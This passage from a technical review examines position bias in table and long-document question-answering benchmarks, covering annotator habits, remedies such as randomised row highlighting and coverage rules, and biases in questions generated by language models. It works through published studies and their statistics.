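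A similar pattern appears in long documents. For *DocScope*, Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used a language model to help write 1,124 questions about 273 PDFs averaging 51 pages, and had people mark the evidence. Accuracy generally fell, though unevenly, as the number of evidence pages rose. It fell more clearly when the pages were far apart or formed several separate groups.

Feng and colleagues compared the spread of the evidence with the number of pages, so their result doesn't show that spread matters more than location. They also didn't move any pages, and questions that connect distant parts of a document may be harder for other reasons. The experiment with faulty rows is therefore better evidence that distance itself causes difficulty.

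In a table benchmark, a tester should therefore vary the position and the spacing of the evidence rows separately.

### Models that reason before answering

*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* found much smaller effects in a different task. The researchers placed the one document that contained an answer at five positions in a list of 20, using 500 questions per language. In English, the gap between a model's best and worst positions was 6.8 points for the small Qwen3-1.7B, but only 2.1 for GPT-5.2 and 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4. The two smaller gaps could be chance, because the highest and lowest of five measurements almost always differ, even when position has no effect.

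Most models still did slightly better with the document at the beginning or end than in the middle. When the researchers switched on thinking mode, in which a model writes a long chain of reasoning before its answer, accuracy varied less with the document's position. They describe thinking models as almost immune to position. To see why, they examined 65 questions on which DeepSeek-V3.2 did better with thinking. In 38.4% of these cases, the model without thinking had failed to reconcile conflicting documents, and in 27.7% it had not picked out the most relevant document.

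That conclusion rests on two DeepSeek models and on tasks without tables. GPT-5 Mini can also reason before answering, yet it showed the largest position effect in the study of faulty tables. A model can stop searching once it finds the one document it needs, but it must check every row to list all the errors. It is reasonable to expect a thinking model to show a small position effect on simple lookups, but not to assume the same for questions that need many rows.

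### Search models that favour the top

Some systems must first find the right table in a large collection. They often use an embedding model, which converts each table and question into a vector (a list of numbers) and ranks tables by how close their vectors are to the question's. In *Semantically Similar, Yet Not Answerable*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) tested two such models on pairs of tables that differed only in the position of the relevant row. Both tables contained the answer, so a model unaffected by position should have preferred each about half the time.

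Qwen3-Embedding-4B ranked the table with the row at the top above the one with the row in the middle in 83% of comparisons, and above the one with the row at the bottom in 83% as well. For the other model, Stella, the figures were 61% and 63%. The published rates fit a set of 70 questions, which would make the top-versus-middle results 40 out of 48 for Qwen and 22 out of 36 for Stella. Qwen's result is very unlikely to be chance, but chance would produce a result as uneven as Stella's about a quarter of the time.

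The paper shows clearly that one of the two models strongly favours the top, but its figures don't quite support the general preference for earlier rows that it describes. When choosing between the bottom and the middle, both models chose the bottom slightly more often, at 59% and 58%, though with so few questions those results could also be chance.

An embedding model compresses the whole table into a vector before it receives the question, so it can't go back to row 40 if the question is about that row. A language model that answers from a prompt has the table and the question together. This difference may explain why position effects remain strong in search even where they have become small in question answering.

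In the experiment by Yu and colleagues, spreading the training evidence evenly across positions reduced the retrievers' sensitivity to position by 56 to 87% on tests designed to measure it. Some models still kept a preference from their earlier training or their design.

### Measuring the direction for each model

Position effects differ between models and tasks, so the same skewed dataset can raise one model's score and lower another's, as with models A and B in the earlier example.

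To correct for this, a benchmark's makers need to move the rows and retest each model they rank, using the same task, prompt and tools as in the benchmark. They can't use a single adjustment for all models, or position effects measured in an older study. Whether the question comes before or after the table may also matter, because it determines whether the first or last rows are closest to the question.

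Moving rows measures only the part of the regional differences that row position causes. This helps explain where the differences come from, but the distortion formula still requires the accuracy on each region's own questions.

### Why a fall after shuffling doesn't prove annotator bias

How far a score falls on shuffled tables depends partly on the model. *ROBUT* reports that TAPEX lost 11.2 points and TableFormer 0.1 on the same dataset. The annotators' habits were identical in both cases, so a lower score alone does not prove that they favoured certain rows.

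Annotators' preference for early rows can contribute to a fall in accuracy when rows are shuffled. Shuffling spreads the evidence evenly, so if position were the only thing that affected accuracy, the fall would equal the distortion caused by the original skew. That distortion is at most the share of questions whose evidence would have to move to make the spread even, multiplied by the accuracy gap between the model's best and worst regions of the table. In the example of 300 questions, the share is 22%, so a fall of 11.2 points would require a gap of more than 50 points. WikiTableQuestions may have a stronger skew, but it is more likely that something else accounts for part of TAPEX's loss.

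A model may do worse after a shuffle even if annotators asked about every row equally often. If the table was sorted by gold medals, a model that picks the first row when asked for the most gold medals will fail once the rows are shuffled. In a long table, shuffling may move evidence from near the top to below the point where the input is truncated. A model may also have learned from other data to expect tables in a sensible order.

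A model that ignores row order will score the same after the rows are shuffled, however skewed the questions are, so a stable score doesn't show that the questions cover the tables evenly.

To find out whether annotators favour early rows, researchers have to count how often evidence rows appear at each position. A shuffling test can then show how much any skew matters to a given model, if the tester separates the possible causes of a drop in accuracy. Using only tables that fit within the input limit rules out truncation. Shuffling the other rows while leaving the evidence rows in place shows how much accuracy the model loses from disorder alone. If it loses as much as in a full shuffle, the position of the evidence probably had little to do with the drop.

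## Collecting questions with randomised highlighting and coverage requirements

Dataset makers can try to prevent position skew while annotators are writing the questions. Randomised highlighting marks randomly chosen rows in the annotation interface for annotators to write questions about. Under a coverage requirement, the makers accept a question or batch of questions only if it draws on specified parts of the input.

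Chen and colleagues highlighted parts of each table for HybridQA, and Zhao and colleagues combined highlighting with a coverage requirement for QTSumm. *TempTabQA* mainly relied on changing the tables. In *A German-Language Dataset and Annotation Tool for Tabular Question Answering* (2025), Karapandžić and Hellwig presented a tool that chooses the row for the annotator.

| Dataset | Items | Tables | Annotators | Pay |
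|---|---|---|---|---|
| HybridQA | 69,611 questions | 13,000 | Mechanical Turk workers | $2.30 for six questions |
| QTSumm | 7,111 queries with summaries | 2,934 | 17 graduate students | About $1.50 for three queries or one summary, plus bonuses |
| *TempTabQA* | 11,454 questions | 1,208 | Mechanical Turk workers | About $0.75 for three questions, plus bonuses |
| German dataset | 1,649 questions | 360 | Staff of a research institute | Not reported |

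### Highlighted regions and a check on each batch

Answering a HybridQA question requires facts from both a Wikipedia table and the pages linked from its cells. For example, a question might use the table to identify an Olympic flag bearer and ask for a fact from that person's page. Chen and colleagues chose tables with 5 to 20 rows, a size they considered suitable for workers to view. They kept at most the first 12 sentences of each linked page's introduction.

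Each worker received one table with its passages and wrote six questions and answers. To counter the workers' preference for the top of the table, the researchers highlighted regions spread evenly over the tables and encouraged workers to ask about those regions. They describe no rule against questions about other rows.

Workers had also preferred the first few sentences of the passages, so the researchers rejected any batch of six questions whose answers all came from around those sentences. A program looked for each answer in the passages, and five graduate students in computer science decided which batches to accept.

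One answer from further down the passage is enough to satisfy this rule. In the finished dataset, 56% of answers come from passages, or about three in a batch of six. Suppose a worker takes each of those three from the opening sentences 80% of the time, independently of the others. The rule would reject about half of that worker's batches (0.8³ = 51%) and accept the rest, even though most of the passage answers in the accepted batches would also come from the opening sentences. The rule could also be unfair to careful workers. If a batch had only one passage answer and "the first few sentences" meant three out of 12, a worker who used all the sentences equally would have a one-in-four chance of rejection.

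Workers earned $2.30 per batch, which took 12 minutes on average, or about $11.50 an hour. They wrote about 78,000 questions. The researchers then removed questions with answers that they couldn't trace or that were longer than 20 words, and questions for which a simple text search could find the right passage without the table. The 13,000 batches cost about $30,000, or 43 cents per remaining question, excluding Amazon's fees and the checkers' time.

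### Two highlighted rows in every summary

Each item in QTSumm pairs a query about a table with a paragraph-long summary that answers it. Zhao and colleagues hired graduate students because Mechanical Turk workers had not produced good enough data in a preliminary study. Each student had two hours of training.

One student read a table and wrote two or three queries, imagining a user who wanted information from it. The interface highlighted randomly chosen rows, and the student had to write queries whose summaries would cover at least two of them. A different student then wrote each summary and recorded the numbers of the rows it used. Finally, the query writers checked the summaries against their queries and corrected mistakes.

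The work took about 1,400 hours over 40 days, at $9 to $13 an hour. Wages therefore came to roughly $13,000 to $18,000, or $1.80 to $2.60 for each query and its summary. That is several times HybridQA's cost per question, but most of the difference is probably because annotators wrote whole paragraphs, not because of the highlighting.

### How often chance satisfies the rule

The strictness of QTSumm's rule depends on how many rows the interface highlighted, and neither the paper nor its appendix gives the number. The median table has ten rows and the median summary uses four. Suppose a query writer ignores the highlighting and every summary uses rows 1 to 4. If the interface highlights h of the ten rows at random, the chance that at least two of them are in the top four is

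P = 1 − [C(6, h) + 4 × C(6, h − 1)] / C(10, h)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The first term in the brackets counts the selections that include none of the top four rows, and the second counts those that include exactly one. With four highlighted rows, there are 210 possible selections. Fifteen include none of the top four and 80 include exactly one, so the remaining 115, or 55%, satisfy the rule.

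The last column of the table below is for a slightly more cooperative writer, who starts with rows 1 to 4 and replaces only as many of them with highlighted rows as the rule requires.

| Rows highlighted | Rule satisfied by chance | Share of evidence from the top four rows, with minimal compliance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13% | 70% |
| 3 | 33% | 79% |
| 4 | 55% | 87% |
| 5 | 74% | 93% |

An even spread would put 40% of the evidence in the top four rows. If only two rows are highlighted and both are compulsory, the top four could still supply 70%, because the writer chooses the other two rows in each summary. These figures are for someone who makes as little effort as possible, and QTSumm's trained students may well have done better.

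Highlighting a fixed number of rows makes the rule stricter in long tables, where annotators have more rows to neglect. If the software highlights four rows out of 20, a summary that uses the top four rows satisfies the rule by chance only 16% of the time. If it highlights eight, to keep the highlighted share at 40%, the figure rises to 53%.

The division of labour may have weakened the rule further. The query writer was responsible for covering the highlighted rows, but the summary writer decided which rows to use. Suppose Estmark and Hestria are highlighted in the medal table, and the query is "How did the smaller nations do compared with the leaders?" The query writer may expect both nations to appear, but the summary writer could reasonably discuss Arvania, Belmora, Istaria and Jorland.

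Zhao and colleagues do not report comparing the rows each summary used with the highlighted ones. A builder can store both lists and have software return any query whose summary misses the required rows. Showing the highlighting to the summary writer would be less useful, since the writer might then mention those rows even if the query did not call for them.

### Shuffled tables and missing rows

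*TempTabQA* uses Wikipedia info-boxes, which list facts about a single subject, such as an athlete or a company, and average 22 rows in this dataset. All of its questions involve time. The researchers shuffled the tables' contents and changed the order of subsections such as medals and awards. They removed rows that appear in many info-boxes, such as "Born" and "Died", and popular subsections such as an athlete's Olympic results. Each batch covered 12 subject areas, with at most three tables from each. The instructions also asked workers to use several rows in their questions.

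Shuffling a table's rows lets annotators keep using the top rows but makes those rows a random selection from the original table. The evidence is then spread evenly through the original table, without annotators having to read more. This removes the skew only if the benchmark gives models the original tables, because the evidence is still near the top of the shuffled ones. The paper does not specify which order its models received, so it is hard to know how much the shuffling reduced the skew.

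Each annotator should also see the rows in a new random order. In *TempTabQA*, three annotators each wrote three questions about every table. If all three used only the first three rows they saw in a 22-row table, and the order was the same for everyone, they would cover three rows in total. With a different random order for each annotator, they would cover about eight on average.

Removing popular rows is a cruder method. In the medal table, hiding the first three nations might lead annotators to ask about Dravia, Estmark and Falken instead. Hiding facts also prevents annotators from asking about them, even though they may be important to users. The researchers evidently did not remove birth dates everywhere, because one of their sample questions is about the tennis player Roy Emerson's age when he retired.

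The paper gives the pay as "0.75 cents" for three questions, which presumably means 75 cents. At that rate, the 11,454 questions would have cost about $2,900 before bonuses and checking. Exceptional workers sometimes received a bonus of three times the normal pay.

### One row at a time

Karapandžić and Hellwig's tool shows an annotator five random rows from five different tables, each with its column headers but without the other rows. The annotator writes a question for each row and clicks the cell that contains the answer. If a row is unclear or unusable, the annotator enters "ungültig" (German for "invalid"). The tables come from the German statistics office and from the sustainability reports of three Austrian banks.

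Hiding the top of the table stops annotators from choosing it out of habit. The method is also quick. New users took about ten minutes to write their first three questions, but with practice they could write five in five or six minutes. At that speed, the whole dataset would take about 30 hours.

If the other rows are hidden, the annotator can't tell whether a question has only one answer. Someone who saw only Dravia's row in the medal table might ask "Which nation won 6 bronze medals?" without knowing that Jorland also won six. Software could catch many of these cases by searching the column for the same value.

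The "ungültig" option could also bring back a skew if, for example, totals and footnotes were common near the bottom of tables. If annotators rejected 10% of the rows from the top third, 20% from the middle and 30% from the bottom, the accepted questions would be split 38%, 33% and 29%. A builder who lets annotators reject rows should therefore count the rejections by region.

### Suggesting or requiring

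Randomised highlighting and coverage requirements address different causes of the preference for early rows. Highlighting alone may be enough for annotators who simply start reading at the top, since it gives them another place to start. Annotators who want to save effort have no reason to follow a suggestion that means more reading, so only a requirement is likely to work for them.

There is some evidence that highlighting attracts attention. *Understanding the Impact of Text Highlighting in Crowdsourcing Tasks* (2019) describes earlier studies in which students remembered highlighted passages better than other text, and workers copied information from forms more accurately when the relevant fields were highlighted. In another study, highlighting saved time without changing accuracy. But these tasks involved remembering or finding information, which highlighting can guide more easily than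 it can guide making up a question.

If there is a coverage requirement, annotators must not be able to move the highlighting. *FeTaQA* (2021), a dataset of 10,330 table questions with full-sentence answers, let annotators change the highlighted region to match their question. This was reasonable because the highlighting was meant to show which cells the question concerned. With a coverage requirement, annotators could move the highlighting back to the top rows.

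### How many rows to highlight

The best design highlights only as many rows as the annotator has to use. Suppose the rule requires two highlighted rows and the annotator always picks the two nearest the top. In a ten-row table with four randomly highlighted rows, the chosen rows will be at positions 2.2 and 4.4 on average, with a mean of 3.3. If only two rows are highlighted, the annotator must use both, and the mean is 5.5, the same as for an even spread across the table.

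Lookup questions need only one highlighted row. For comparisons, the software can highlight two or three rows and vary the distance between them from question to question. If the benchmark should match a log of user questions, the software can draw rows in the proportions found in the log.

### What the annotator sees

Annotators who can see the whole table can write comparisons and check that an answer is unique, but they are still tempted to use the top rows. A possible compromise, which none of the four projects tried, is to show only the highlighted rows while the annotator drafts a question, then reveal the full table for checking and revision.

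The amount shown on screen at once may also matter. Hofstätter and colleagues gave their students snippets short enough to fit on a typical smartphone screen without scrolling, and the students did not favour the beginning of the text. A long table could similarly be easier to cover if it were split into blocks of about ten rows, shown in random order with the column headers repeated.

However, rearranging the material can separate parts that belong together. When Hofstätter and colleagues swapped the two halves of a snippet, the students were less likely to mark sentences that the swap had cut in two. Shuffling a table causes a similar problem if a row depends on the heading or the row above it.

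### Checking each question or each batch

Requiring every question to involve the highlighted rows is simple to enforce, but it prevents annotators from writing good questions that don't involve them. A rule for the whole batch leaves more freedom. With six questions per table, as in HybridQA, a builder could require two with evidence in the top third of the table, two in the middle third and two in the bottom third. This would be much stricter than HybridQA's rule for passages, which rejected only extreme batches.

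Questions about the whole table need a separate limit, because they satisfy any requirement to use particular rows. Without this limit, an annotator could write only superlative questions and never look closely at the highlighted rows.

Checks for other qualities can also affect where the evidence for accepted questions lies. *LongBench v2* (Bai, Tu and colleagues, 2024) collected 503 multiple-choice questions about long documents and sent back any question that three language models all answered correctly. If a document was too long for the models, the software cut out its middle. Questions about the missing part would have seemed harder and been more likely to pass, so the check may have favoured evidence from the middle of the longest documents. Benchmark builders can detect such effects by comparing the position of the evidence for accepted and rejected questions.

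### Limits per annotator

Bai and colleagues allowed each annotator to write at most 20 questions, to keep the questions varied. The 97 annotators wrote about five each on average. The limit meant that any five people could write at most 20% of the dataset, whereas five annotators wrote about 70% of the questions in CommonsenseQA.

Limiting each annotator's share of the work reduces how much one person's habit can skew the data. In the earlier example, one prolific annotator raised the top three rows' share of the evidence from 30% to 47%. With a 4% limit, the same person could raise it only to about 33%. But if all the annotators prefer the top rows, spreading the work among more of them won't reduce the skew.

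A limit on how many questions each annotator can write makes more sense as a share of the dataset than as a fixed number. With a limit of 20 questions each, a dataset of 10,000 would require training at least 500 annotators. In *TempTabQA*, the 50 most active annotators wrote about 90% of the questions, an average of less than 2% each.

### Paying for the extra reading

If annotators earn a fixed amount per question, a coverage requirement lowers their hourly pay because they have to read further. HybridQA's questions took about two minutes each. If using a highlighted row added 30 seconds, keeping the hourly rate the same would cost about 10 cents more per question.

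The projects that paid bonuses paid them for things other than coverage. Zhao and colleagues doubled the pay for queries that were creative or needed complex reasoning, which may have encouraged students to combine rows but didn't reward them for using lower ones. Bai and colleagues paid 100 yuan for each accepted question, up to 50 yuan more for a longer document and another 50 for a difficult question. They paid nothing for rejected questions, but annotators could revise them up to five times. The project cost about 100,000 yuan, or roughly 200 yuan per question.

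Bonuses can also distort the questions. Bai and colleagues banned stilted questions that were difficult only for the sake of it, and reviewers could reject them. A bonus for using the bottom rows would need a similar safeguard, since the easiest way to earn it would be to attach a bottom row to an otherwise ordinary question.

### Token mentions

An annotator can mention a highlighted row without making it necessary for the answer. If Hestria is highlighted, the question "How many gold medals did Arvania, which finished ahead of Hestria, win?" mentions both countries, but a reader needs only Arvania's row to answer it.

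Chen and colleagues had a similar problem with questions that seemed to need both the table and a passage but didn't. One question was when the "2012 Olympic Burmese runner flag bearer" was born. The table listed only one runner, so the year was unnecessary, and a reader could answer from that person's page alone. The five graduate students looked for and rejected such questions. Chen and colleagues call this the hardest bias they dealt with.

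For table questions with short answers, deleting the highlighted row will usually show whether the question mentions that row without needing it. The test works less well for summaries like QTSumm's, because deleting any row that the summary mentions removes part of the text. A reviewer has to judge whether the query calls for that row.

### Awkward questions and missing comparisons

Randomly chosen rows may have little to do with each other. A student who has to write a question connecting Cordell and Istaria can always ask for the difference between their bronze medal counts, but few people would want to know it. A dataset full of such questions would cover the table evenly but would be a poor test of how models handle sensible requests.

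Some awkward questions are easy to filter out. *FeTaQA* automatically rejected 259 questions that were outside a set length range or had more than two question words. Such a filter catches clumsy wording but not pointless comparisons. Letting annotators request a different pair of rows is a better remedy, provided that the software records each request and draws the replacement from the same regions.

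Showing a single row avoids awkward pairs but also rules out comparisons, totals and superlatives. Every question in the German dataset has its answer in one cell. After further training on the bank tables, a version of TAPAS correctly answered 94.3% of the held-out questions about them, up from 28.5%. The researchers held out question-answer pairs, not whole tables, so the model may have trained on other questions about the same tables. Even so, a score this high suggests that such questions do little to distinguish between good models.

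A benchmark builder could combine methods by using single rows to collect a fixed share of lookup questions and asking different annotators, who see the full table, to write comparison questions. The two sets should have separate scores, because an average would hide the weakness of a model that is good at lookups and poor at everything else.

### Are QTSumm's queries realistic?

Zhao and colleagues describe QTSumm's queries as coming from real-world scenarios. They also criticise earlier datasets that asked models to describe a marked region of a table, because people normally consult tables to find information they want. This criticism is in tension with their own rule, which made students write queries around marked rows. However, QTSumm showed the highlighting only to annotators, whereas the earlier datasets gave the marked region to the model, so a model tested on QTSumm still has to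 find the relevant rows.

The queries seem realistic in form. In a sample of 200, evaluators rated 93.2% at least four out of five for meaningfulness. Many ask for an explanation or analysis, as people often do. One asks which of two racing drivers, who finished second and eighth, performed better and why. A fan might ask that, but a student who had to use two highlighted rows might ask it too.

The choice of rows is harder to defend as realistic. The query writers were imagining a user, had already seen the table and had to cover rows picked at random. QTSumm therefore can't show which parts of a table people ask about. This method is a better fit if the benchmark is meant to test whether models can answer plausible queries about any part of a table.

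### An effect that nobody has measured

No published study appears to compare table questions written with and without these measures, so their effect is unknown. Neither the HybridQA paper nor the QTSumm paper reports how strong the preference for early rows was before the measures or in the finished dataset. *TempTabQA* acknowledges that some bias may remain.

QTSumm's records of the rows used in each summary could show how much skew remains, but measuring the effect of the highlighting would require similar records from before the rule.

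The snippet experiment by Hofstätter and colleagues is the closest thing to a controlled test, but the students in it did not write questions, and they showed no bias, so swapping the halves had nothing to correct.

A proper trial would be inexpensive. Suppose that without highlighting, 55% of questions use the top third of a table, and a builder wants to detect a fall to 40%. If the questions are independent, about 170 in each group would give an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. At HybridQA's rate of 38 cents per question, those 340 questions would cost about $130. If annotators wrote three questions about each table and always took them from the same region, the trial would need three times as many questions and cost about $390.

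The builder should assign annotators at random to work with or without highlighting. Switching the same people between the two would be more efficient, but those who started with highlighting might keep reading further down after it was gone. Recording the time per question and the share of questions that need several rows would also be useful, because highlighting might spread the evidence more evenly by pushing annotators towards simple lookups.

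## When a language model writes the questions

Using a language model to write the questions removes some of the reasons annotators favour the top rows of a table, such as piece-rate pay and fatigue. But models have biases too, and some resemble those of human annotators. These biases can do more damage, because one model often writes the whole dataset.

### Questions from the beginning and the end

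Chan and Chan (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Authentication and Fraud Detection*, wanted a model to write security questions about a user's personal documents. If most questions came from the start of a document, an impostor would have less to find out. The researchers gave ChatGPT-4 and Llama-3.3 three documents and asked each model for 20 questions per document. They then divided each document into four equal-length parts and recorded which part each question came from.

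Both models wrote disproportionately many questions about the beginning and end of the documents. The paper charts the average shares but gives no percentages in its text. An even spread would put 15 of a model's 60 questions in each quarter, and chance would typically shift that number by three or four. Sixty questions are therefore enough to reveal a strong skew, but three documents are a very small sample. If those documents began and ended with their most distinctive facts, the models may have been responding to content rather than position.

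Summaries provide some evidence against that explanation. *ARC* (2025) found that models summarising long legal cases also drew mostly on the beginning and end. Reference summaries of the same cases did not, so the cases themselves don't seem to explain the pattern. In the paper's other dataset, though, the important arguments were distributed more like the models' selections.

Questions about short texts seem more evenly spread. In *Can LLMs Ask Good Questions?*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had four models write four questions about each of 256 Wikipedia paragraphs. GPT-4o identified the sentences needed to answer each question, and these were spread fairly evenly over the paragraphs. Both this study and the security-question test included Llama-3.3, so the difference isn't simply due to the choice of models. Text length is a likely explanation, but neither study varied it. If length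 is the cause, a model may cover a ten-row table quite well but neglect the middle of a 200-row table.

Models and people both favour the beginning of a table. People may also share models' preference for the end, since Zhao and colleagues suspected that the annotators of WikiTableQuestions favoured both ends.

### Old give-away words and new ones

Poliak, who co-wrote one of the 2018 studies of hypothesis-only models, later repeated the test on data written by language models. For *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (Proebsting and Poliak, 2024), the researchers gave three models the instructions that SNLI's workers had received. Each model wrote true, possible and false sentences for a third of the captions in SNLI's training set. They then trained two classifiers on the sentences without the captions. One was Naive Bayes, which relies on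 how often each word occurs with each label, and the other was BERT. Guessing would be right about a third of the time. The accuracies, in per cent, were as follows:

| Writer of the sentences | Naive Bayes | BERT | BERT trained on people's sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (SNLI) | 64 | 72 | 72 |
| Mistral 7B | 80 | 86 | 65 |
| Llama-2 70B | 85 | 91 | 70 |
| GPT-4 | 92 | 96 | 88 |

All three models' sentences were easier to classify than people's. Some of the cues appear to be the same (last column). A classifier trained only on people's sentences classified 88% of GPT-4's correctly, compared with 72% of people's. Like the workers, the models used general words such as "person" and "outdoors" in true sentences, added purposes and feelings to possible ones, and used negation in false ones.

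Other cues were new. GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" in more than 10,000 of its false sentences, over a fifth of the total. Mistral most often used "sitting on a bench". Thousands of workers are unlikely to choose the same activity, but a model given the same instructions each time tends to repeat itself. Many of the give-away words also appeared in the prompt, much as human annotators copy the examples in their instructions.

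The usual quality check, which is to verify the labels, would not have revealed that GPT-4's labels were much easier to guess than those in SNLI, the human data. When the researchers labelled 300 sentence pairs from each source themselves, they agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels and 92.7% of SNLI's. All three models are now old, so these figures are a reason to test newer models but don't show how those models behave.

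### Where models put the right option

A model that writes a multiple-choice question also chooses the position of the correct answer. In *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?*, Tang, Duan and Cai (2026) had ten language models write questions about school subjects and news articles, and five vision-language models write questions about pictures. Llama models often put the correct answer at A, Qwen and DeepSeek models at B, and Gemini models at B or C. Almost all the models used D too rarely.

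The researchers also had the language models write the options without letter labels. The table shows how often five of the models put the correct answer first. An even spread would put it first 25% of the time.

| Model | With letters | Without letters |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.9% | 56.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 19.9% | 42.3% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 13.4% | 23.9% |
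| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 11.2% | 10.8% |

Nine of the ten models put the correct answer first more often when the options had no letters. People tend to do this too, and Malaviya and colleagues counted typing the correct option first as one sign of a shortcut. It is natural to write the right answer and then invent wrong ones. The preference for B or C seems to depend on the model and on whether the options have letters.

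When correct answers appear more often in some positions than others, test-takers can raise their scores by favouring those positions. On a test that Llama-3.1-8B wrote with lettered options, always choosing A would score about 48%. Asking the models to balance the positions of correct answers helped, especially with larger models and those that reason before answering, but smaller models still had difficulty.

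Tang and colleagues also tried changing a small Llama model's internal activity while it was writing. This moved the correct answer from A to B in up to 22% of cases, but it sometimes changed the question too, so that one about the world's largest desert became one about the largest continent. Shuffling the finished options in code is simpler and doesn't change the question, but it works only if no option refers to another, as "both A and B" does.

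### Why "choose at random" doesn't work

Table rows need a different remedy, because shuffling them after the question is written doesn't change which facts the question is about. Telling the model to choose a row at random is unreliable. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that GPT-4o, when asked 200 times for a random whole number from 1 to 100, gave 42 in 78% of its answers. When told not to pick 42, it gave 37 in 52%. For numbers from 1 to 10, it chose 7 in 97% of its answers. If it picked rows of the medal table in the same way, nearly every question would be about Galdor. A table gives a model more to go on than a range of numbers, so the rows it picks most often might well be different, but there is little reason to expect an even spread.

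Some newer models have the same problem. In *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost always answered "tails" when asked to toss a coin in English, Chinese or Spanish, but answered "heads" more often in French. Kimi-K2.5 chose numbers from −10 to 10 almost evenly in English, but in Chinese it chose one number far more often than the others. A prompt that produces evenly spread answers in one language may therefore not do so after a benchmark builder translates it.

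GPT-4o matched a target distribution much more closely when Jang and colleagues asked for a list of examples in one call. The share of answers that would have to change to match the target averaged 52% when the model gave one answer per call and 3% when it gave a list. An auditor can use the same measure for skew across table regions. Asking for ten questions in one call may therefore give better coverage than ten separate calls. But these targets had at most five options, and the prompt stated the probability of each, so choosing among hundreds of cells is harder.

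### Drawing the row in code

Random selection is safer when ordinary software makes the choice and the model only writes the question. Ye, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *When TableQA Meets Noise*, built two sets of questions about large tables, using some prompts that supply the selection and others that leave it to the model. The appendix describes drawing a random cell, row or block of cells and having a model write a question from it. But the prompt for single cells has no place to insert a chosen cell. Instead, the model receives the whole table and an instruction to "Randomly select one cell in the table as the answer", ten times over. The prompt for rows includes the whole table and a separate field containing the selected row. The model must write four questions that use this row and avoid phrases such as "selected row", which would mean nothing to the person or model answering.

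The code chooses which row the model starts from in the row prompt, while the cell prompt leaves that choice to the model. Human reviewers checked all the questions for correctness but not coverage, correcting wrong answers and discarding invalid questions. About 81% of the questions in each set needed no change. *TabScope* (2026) still uses the cell prompt, with slightly different wording, again alongside a prompt that supplies the row.

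A builder can improve on the row prompt by drawing the column as well, since a model given a whole row may keep writing questions about the first few columns. The program picks a region according to the reference distribution, then a row within that region, then a column. If it draws row 8 and "Silver" from the medal table, the model receives the table, the name Hestria and the value 6, and must write a question whose answer is 6. The program sets the correct answer in advance, which avoids many of the errors that Ye and colleagues had to fix by hand. In their two datasets, the model's answer was wrong for 12.7% and 16.4% of the questions.

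For questions that compare rows, the program can draw two or more. It should store the row numbers with each question, although these only record which rows the model was asked to use. As with questions written by human annotators, deleting a row and trying the question again will show whether it needs that row.

### One section at a time

For long documents, builders often divide the text and generate questions from each part. Chan and Chan used this remedy and asked for the same number of questions from each segment. This makes coverage equal across segments, but the same preference for certain positions could reappear within each one. If a model received a forty-row table in four blocks of ten and always used the first and last rows of each block, its questions would cover only rows 1, 10, 11, 20, 21, 30, 31 and 40. An audit by quarters would still show an even spread.

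The main design choice is whether the model also receives the rest of the material. In *CGPT* (2026), which generates questions to help search systems find tables, the model receives one piece of a table at a time and must write several types of question, including ones about rankings and totals. This is a reasonable way to train a search system, but it could produce wrong answers in a question-answering benchmark. If a model received only rows 6 to 10 of the medal table, its answer for the most silver medals would be Falken, with 8, but the full table shows that Belmora won 13.

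*PosIR* (2026), a benchmark for search systems, avoids this by always giving the model the whole document. Its software picks the first, middle or final third at random and prompts the model to base the question mainly on that part. The model can check the wider context, but it may also use evidence from outside the chosen third, so the builder has to verify where the evidence is.

*An Empirical Study of Position Bias in Modern Information Retrieval* (2025) compromises by giving the model a 256-word piece of text and a summary of the whole passage. The researchers asked for complex questions but still got many simple ones, such as questions about a name. A summary may not have enough detail to connect distant parts of a text. For tables, supplying both the full table and the chosen rows seems better if the table fits in the prompt.

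### XL-DocBench and its document tree

*XL-DocBench* (2026) combines generation by section with filtering and human checks. It contains 1,519 questions about professional documents, such as annual reports and clinical guidelines, whose median length is 211 pages. Software turns each document into a tree, with chapters and sections as branches and pages as leaves. It then selects several branches, and a model uses their summaries to propose a question that should require all of them.

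A second step tests whether the question needs every branch. The software leaves out one branch at a time and rejects the question if a model ever judges that the remaining branches are enough to answer it. The model then gradually receives more detailed content and rewrites the questions that pass to make them more specific.

The next filters remove faulty questions and artefacts, such as pointless arithmetic with page numbers. The filter that rejected the most questions is a partial-input baseline applied to single items. A model receives the question without the document, and the software discards the question if the model can infer the answer. This catches answer cues but not uneven coverage, and it could create a new skew. For a table of Olympic results, a model is more likely to know who won than who came eighth, so the filter might remove more questions about the top row. It might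 also miss a phrase like "swimming in a pool", which gives the label away only to someone who knows the rest of the dataset. Counting repeated phrases across all the questions would easily find it.

Finally, 194 experts with access to the full documents answered the questions again and marked the pages and passages that supported each answer. Of 3,550 generated questions, 2,104 passed this check. The researchers then removed the easier ones, which left 1,519.

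For the final questions, the software had proposed an average of 9.13 evidence pages per question, while the experts marked only 2.30. For 416 questions (27%), the experts marked a single page, even though the tree method was meant to produce questions that need several parts of a document. An audit based on the software's pages would have spread each question's evidence over about four times as many pages, which could make the coverage look much more even than it was.

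The tree makes it easy to control coverage, but the quotas in *XL-DocBench* are for subject areas and types of reasoning. A builder who also wants questions from every part of a document would need to add a quota for position.

### Coverage figures that look too good

No published study appears to have counted which rows models use when they write table questions. The closest measurement is from Eida, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *From Tables to Quantified Statements*, who had four open models write statements about 100 invented tables. Each table had 15 rows, and each model wrote 20 statements per table, using words such as "all", "some", "no" and "most". The researchers measured coverage as

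coverage = rows used by at least one statement / rows in the table

Coverage ranged from 92% to 100%, but this is weak evidence that models use almost the whole table. A single statement such as "All patients are over 40" uses every row and brings coverage to 100%, whatever the other 19 statements are about. A program that wrote 20 lookup questions about a 15-row table, drawing the row for each one at random, would cover only about 75% of the rows on average because some rows would come up more than once, even though its method has no position skew.

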